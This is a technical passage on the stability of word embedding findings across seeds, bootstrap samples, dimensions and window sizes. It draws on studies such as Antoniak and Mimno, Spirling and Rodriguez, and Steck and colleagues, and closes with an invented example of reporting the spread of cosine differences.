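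The number of neighbours also affects the result. *Word Embeddings* (2020), a study of stability and changes in meaning, found that which words look most stable can depend on the number of neighbours, so the overlap is worth reporting for 5, 10 and 50 neighbours. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) averages the overlap over the whole vocabulary, which is useful for comparing training methods. For a claim about a few words, the overlap for those words matters more.

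### Resampled documents

New seeds show how much a result depends on the training program, but the corpus is itself a sample of what its authors could have written. Antoniak and Mimno tested both sources of variation. They trained 100-dimensional vectors on six small corpora, including court opinions and posts from the discussion site Reddit, and compared three designs with 50 models each:

- the same documents in the same order
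- the same documents in random order
- a bootstrap sample, which draws as many documents as the corpus has, at random and with repeats allowed

A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the documents and includes others more than once. For all four training methods they tested, bootstrap sampling made the cosine similarities vary more. These are the first five neighbours of "pregnancy" in three skip-gram models, each trained on a different bootstrap sample of opinions from an American appeals court:

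| Run | Nearest words |
|---|---|
| 1 | viability, pregnancies, abortion, abortions, fetus |
| 5 | trimester, surgery, incarceration, visit, arrival |
| 7 | abdomen, tenure, stepfather, wife, groin |

Antoniak and Mimno point out that the first list suggests the judges associate pregnancy with abortion, while the second suggests they associate it with prisons and family visits. The full lists of ten for runs 1 and 7 have no words in common.

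Long documents increase the variation between bootstrap samples. A court opinion may repeat a rare word dozens of times, so the word's vector can depend heavily on whether a sample includes that opinion. Sampling single sentences reduces the variation, but it also makes it harder to see how much a finding depends on a few documents, because part of nearly every long document stays in each sample. For a claim about judges in general, it is better to sample whole opinions, or to sample authors if a few of them wrote most of the documents.

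GloVe vectors trained on posts from a Reddit science forum were steadier. "Selection" was the nearest word to "evolution" in all seven runs that Antoniak and Mimno list, but "human" and "humans" came second and third in one run and were missing from the top ten in another.

Studies of change over time or between regions also need a baseline, since two separately trained models always differ somewhat. In *Word Embeddings*, Spirling and Rodriguez (2019) took 100 words from speeches in the US Congress, gave a random half of each word's occurrences a new label, and trained a vector for each half. The distance between the two vectors can serve as the baseline, because both halves have the same meaning and the distance comes from chance. If a word's vectors for 1990 and 2010 are no further apart than this, they aren't evidence that its meaning changed. The halves should contain as many occurrences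 as the two periods do, because vectors based on fewer occurrences vary more.

### Several dimensions and windows

Spirling and Rodriguez tested whether political scientists' results depend on their embedding settings. They trained 250 GloVe models on 1.4 million congressional speeches, using ten random seeds for each combination of five dimensions (50 to 450) and five window sizes (1 to 48 words). They then ranked the whole vocabulary by similarity to each of 100 random words and ten political terms, and compared the rankings across models.

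All the correlations between settings were above 0.5. The window mattered more than the dimension, especially when comparing a one-word window with wider ones. At 300 dimensions, the rankings of the political terms' neighbours from windows of 6 and 48 words had a correlation of 0.92. Spirling and Rodriguez recommend 300 dimensions and a window of 6, and advise against combining fewer than 100 dimensions with a narrow window.

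This is reassuring about the overall arrangement of the words, but less so about short lists of neighbours, because a correlation over tens of thousands of words can be high even if the top ten words change. Spirling and Rodriguez also suggest that their recommended settings are stable enough to make repeated runs unnecessary, but their own repeated runs varied only the seed and used a corpus of 340 million words. Antoniak and Mimno's results show why a user with a small corpus should still do repeated runs.

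Spirling and Rodriguez also compared the models with people. A hundred online workers each wrote ten associations for each political term, and the most frequent answers became the human list. Other workers saw one word from this list and one from a model, and chose the better match for the term. A model scored 100% if workers chose its word half the time. The model trained on Congress with the recommended settings scored 69%. GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire scored 86%, although the draft's advice section gives 80%. The published version, *Word Embeddings* (2022), also concludes that pretrained vectors come close to or surpass human coders.

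The test shows that pretrained vectors match ordinary people's associations, but not that they capture how members of Congress use a word. If politicians use "welfare" in an unusual way, a model that learns this from their speeches could score worse than one that reflects everyday usage. A single pretrained table also can't show differences between Republicans and Democrats, because it has only one vector for each word.

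### A sweep from 10 to 200 dimensions

*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) is a good example of the third step. A language model wrote a description of about 500 words for each of 363 American urban areas. The study averaged the word vectors in each description and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the areas into five groups.

To test the groups, it estimated how employment in each area responds over the ten years after a shock, and calculated the share of the variation in these responses that lies between groups. It then divided this share by the average share for random groups of the same sizes. Grouping the areas by statistics on industry, education and population, without any text, gave a ratio of 15.5.

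| Method | Ratio at 50 dimensions | Result from 10 to 200 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 25.7 | No trend |
| SVD | 21.8 | No trend |
| CBOW | 20.4 | Switches between levels that differ by a factor of two |

As noted earlier, the CBOW result switched between two levels because some groupings were nearly tied, even though k-means restarted 500 times and kept the best fit. If 20.4 is near the higher level, the lower one is around 10, and at that level the text would do worse than the statistics. A researcher who tried only 50 dimensions wouldn't know that the result could switch.

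When groupings are nearly tied, one can count how often each pair of areas falls in the same group over many runs, and draw conclusions only about pairs that are usually grouped together. This is worth doing for skip-gram and SVD too, because two quite different groupings can have the same ratio.

A result that is stable across dimensions can still depend on another setting. The SVD ratio was 21.8 when the context was the whole description but only 12.1 with a window of five words. The order of the text methods also kept changing as the number of groups varied from two to ten, but skip-gram and SVD beat the statistics for six of the seven numbers tried. The claim that text helps is therefore much better supported than the claim that skip-gram is the best way to use it.

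### When the distances stop changing

*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* also gives a reason to expect flat curves: its theorem that surplus dimensions are harmless when every document is a mixture of K topics and there is no noise. The theorem includes a formula for the distances. For each word v, let b_v be the list of its probabilities in the K topics, each divided by the word's probability in the whole corpus. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the topics' shares across documents. If the inner products of the word vectors reproduce the table of co-occurrence ratios minus 1, the squared distance between the vectors of words v and u is

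(b_v − b_u)ᵀ Σ (b_v − b_u)

The embedding's dimension doesn't appear in this formula. For example, suppose there are two topics, and the first topic's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One word is three times as likely in the first topic as in the second, so its b is (1.5, 0.5). Another word has the reverse, (0.5, 1.5). The formula gives a squared distance of 1/3 between them, or a distance of about 0.58, whether the vectors have one dimension or 300. An embedding needs at least K − 1 dimensions to reproduce the table.

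The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Every word in a document is an independent draw from the document's mixture of topics, so word order doesn't matter.
- No topic is a blend of the others, and the topics' shares vary in K − 1 independent ways across documents.
- Every word in the vocabulary has some chance of appearing.
- The embedding reproduces the true table exactly, with no sampling noise.

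Skip-gram and GloVe don't meet the last assumption even with unlimited text, because they fit logarithms of the ratios. Taking logarithms generally creates many more patterns, so there is no longer a threshold at K − 1. For skip-gram, the study proves that the distances still match those in the formula up to a limited distortion. This weaker result requires every pair of words to co-occur, which doesn't happen in real corpora. It also applies to the table skip-gram is trained to approximate, not to the trained vectors. In simulations, the strongest K − 1 patterns made up 88% of the logarithmic table's total strength with two topics and 91% with three, so the approximation was good. The study has no such result for CBOW with more than one context word.

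The flat curves are therefore consistent with the theorem but don't determine K. Sorting areas into only five groups probably depends on a few strong directions, so 10 dimensions might be enough even if the descriptions contain 50 topics. Comparing two similar words on the same corpus requires a separate sweep over dimensions.

### More memory, fewer changed predictions

Short vectors can make results less stable as well as less detailed. Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained vectors on two copies of Wikipedia collected about a year apart. They used the vectors in programs that judge sentiment or find names, and counted how many predictions changed from one copy to the other. They tried 25 to 800 dimensions and rounded the numbers to between 1 and 32 bits. Below about 1,000 bits per word, the percentage of changed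 predictions was roughly

C − 1.3 log₂ M

where M is the number of bits per word and C depends on the task. Each doubling of memory therefore prevented about 1.3 points of disagreement. Going from 25 to 200 dimensions at four bits per number doubles the memory three times, so it should prevent about 3.9 points. Doubling the precision helped slightly more than doubling the dimension, by 1.4 points compared with 1.2, but precision above four bits made little difference.

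The formula is little help with the usual choice between 100 and 300 dimensions. Leszczynski and colleagues found that the benefit levels off after about 1,000 bits per word, and at 32 bits per number, even 100 dimensions take up 3,200.

They also looked for a way to predict disagreement without training the programs. In linear regression, the predictions for the training words are UUᵀy, where y holds the correct answers and U the directions of the embedding's patterns, without their strengths. Two embeddings with directions U and Ũ therefore disagree by

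‖(UUᵀ − ŨŨᵀ) y‖² / ‖y‖²

Their eigenspace instability measure averages the numerator and the denominator over the answers one might want to predict. Its rank correlation with the actual disagreement was between 0.68 and 0.84. The overlap of nearest neighbours did about as well or better, at 0.74 to 0.92, while the PIP loss, which compares all inner products, ranged from −0.40 to 0.56. Neighbour overlap is also much easier to explain, so it is a sensible default for comparing runs.

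Stability isn't the same as accuracy, however. A table that gave every word the same vector would be perfectly stable and useless.

### Another measure of similarity

Cosine similarity can depend on a scaling of the coordinates that the data don't determine. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for linear models that recommend products. These models predict a customer's interest from the inner product of a customer vector and a product vector. Stretching a coordinate in one set of vectors and shrinking it by the same factor in the other changes the cosines but not the predictions, as Carrington and colleagues showed for skip-gram.

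The same change can reverse a ranking of words. Suppose "doctor" is (2, 1), "nurse" is (1, 0) and "engineer" is (0, 1). "Doctor" has a cosine of 0.89 with "nurse" and 0.45 with "engineer". Multiplying the second coordinate by 4 gives (2, 4), (1, 0) and (0, 4), and the two cosines swap.

Whether a model's dimensions can be rescaled freely depends on the penalty that keeps its numbers small during training. Steck and colleagues compared two penalties. The first applies only to the predictions and leaves the scaling open. In an extreme case, they could choose a scaling that gave every pair of different products a cosine of 0. The second applies to the two sets of vectors separately and fixes the scaling, leaving only rotations, which don't affect cosines.

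Skip-gram and GloVe normally have neither penalty, and both fit inner products between word and context vectors, so their objectives don't determine the scaling. Lauretig (2019), in *Identification, Interpretability, and Bayesian Word Embeddings*, similarly warns social scientists that word embeddings are not "identified", meaning that the data don't single out one solution.

In practice, the training procedure mostly settles the scaling. Let W hold the word vectors, C the context vectors, and G the slope of the objective for each cell of WCᵀ. A small training step of size η changes W by −ηGC and C by −ηGᵀW. Ignoring terms in η², WᵀW and CᵀC then both change by the same amount:

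−η (WᵀGC + CᵀGᵀW)

The difference between WᵀW and CᵀC therefore stays close to its starting value, which is near zero if all the vectors start out short. Multiplying a coordinate by 4 in W and dividing it by 4 in C would make the difference large, so ordinary skip-gram training is unlikely to produce that scaling. This supports Yin and Shen's assumption that skip-gram divides each pattern's strength evenly between words and contexts. The argument is less exact for GloVe, which adjusts the step size separately for each number it learns.

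Steck and colleagues' result therefore doesn't make the cosines from a standard skip-gram program arbitrary. It is more of a concern when comparing vectors from different programs, or after a step such as whitening, which rescales the coordinates. Two tests can help:

- If the context vectors are available, compare two words by the cosine between their rows of WCᵀ, which hold their predicted associations with every context. Rescaling can't change these.
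- If only the word vectors are available, as with most pretrained tables, remove the average vector and the strongest few components and see whether the result holds. This changes what the vectors represent, so a different result is a warning but doesn't disprove the finding.

### Reporting the spread

A map of word vectors shows one run reduced to two dimensions, where even "cat" and "dog" may merge. A list of a word's neighbours with the share of runs in which each appeared is more informative, as is the range across runs of the difference between two cosines. Spirling and Rodriguez point out that averaging separately trained vectors makes no sense because they lie in different spaces, so the similarities should be averaged instead. *Embedding Regression* (2023) offers a method for comparing how groups use a word, with tests of statistical significance.

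Here is an invented example. A researcher asks whether a newspaper associates nuclear power with danger more than coal power, and trains 40 models at each of three dimensions, each on a different bootstrap sample of the articles. The last two columns describe the cosine of "nuclear" with "danger" minus the cosine of "coal" with "danger":

| Dimensions | "Nuclear" and "danger" | "Coal" and "danger" | Average difference | Range without the highest and lowest run |
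|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.52 | 0.57 | −0.05 | −0.09 to −0.01 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| 300 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 |

"Nuclear" is closer than "coal" to "danger" at 100 and 300 dimensions, but "coal" is closer at 25. The sign of the difference is the same in nearly every run at each dimension, so neither result is due to the seed or a few articles. The researcher can report that "nuclear" is closer at 100 and 300 dimensions, but should also report the reversal at 25.

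One explanation is that 25 dimensions capture only broad topics, and that articles about mining accidents pull "coal" towards "danger". If so, models with 50 and 75 dimensions should show where the order changes, and the 25-dimensional vectors should also fail to separate other pairs of words that clearly differ. If they separate such pairs well, we have no good reason to dismiss them, and the finding depends on the dimension.

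Agreement between two of the three dimensions doesn't settle the question, because trying 10, 15 and 20 dimensions as well could produce a different majority. All the cosines in the table get smaller as the dimension rises, so only the order of the words is comparable across dimensions. A cosine of 0.08 at 100 dimensions and 0.06 at 300 therefore doesn't show that the association is stronger at 100. Even if the order held at every dimension, it would show only that the newspaper uses "nuclear" in contexts more like those of "danger". An article arguing that nuclear power is not dangerous could contribute to that similarity, so the researcher still has to read some of the articles.
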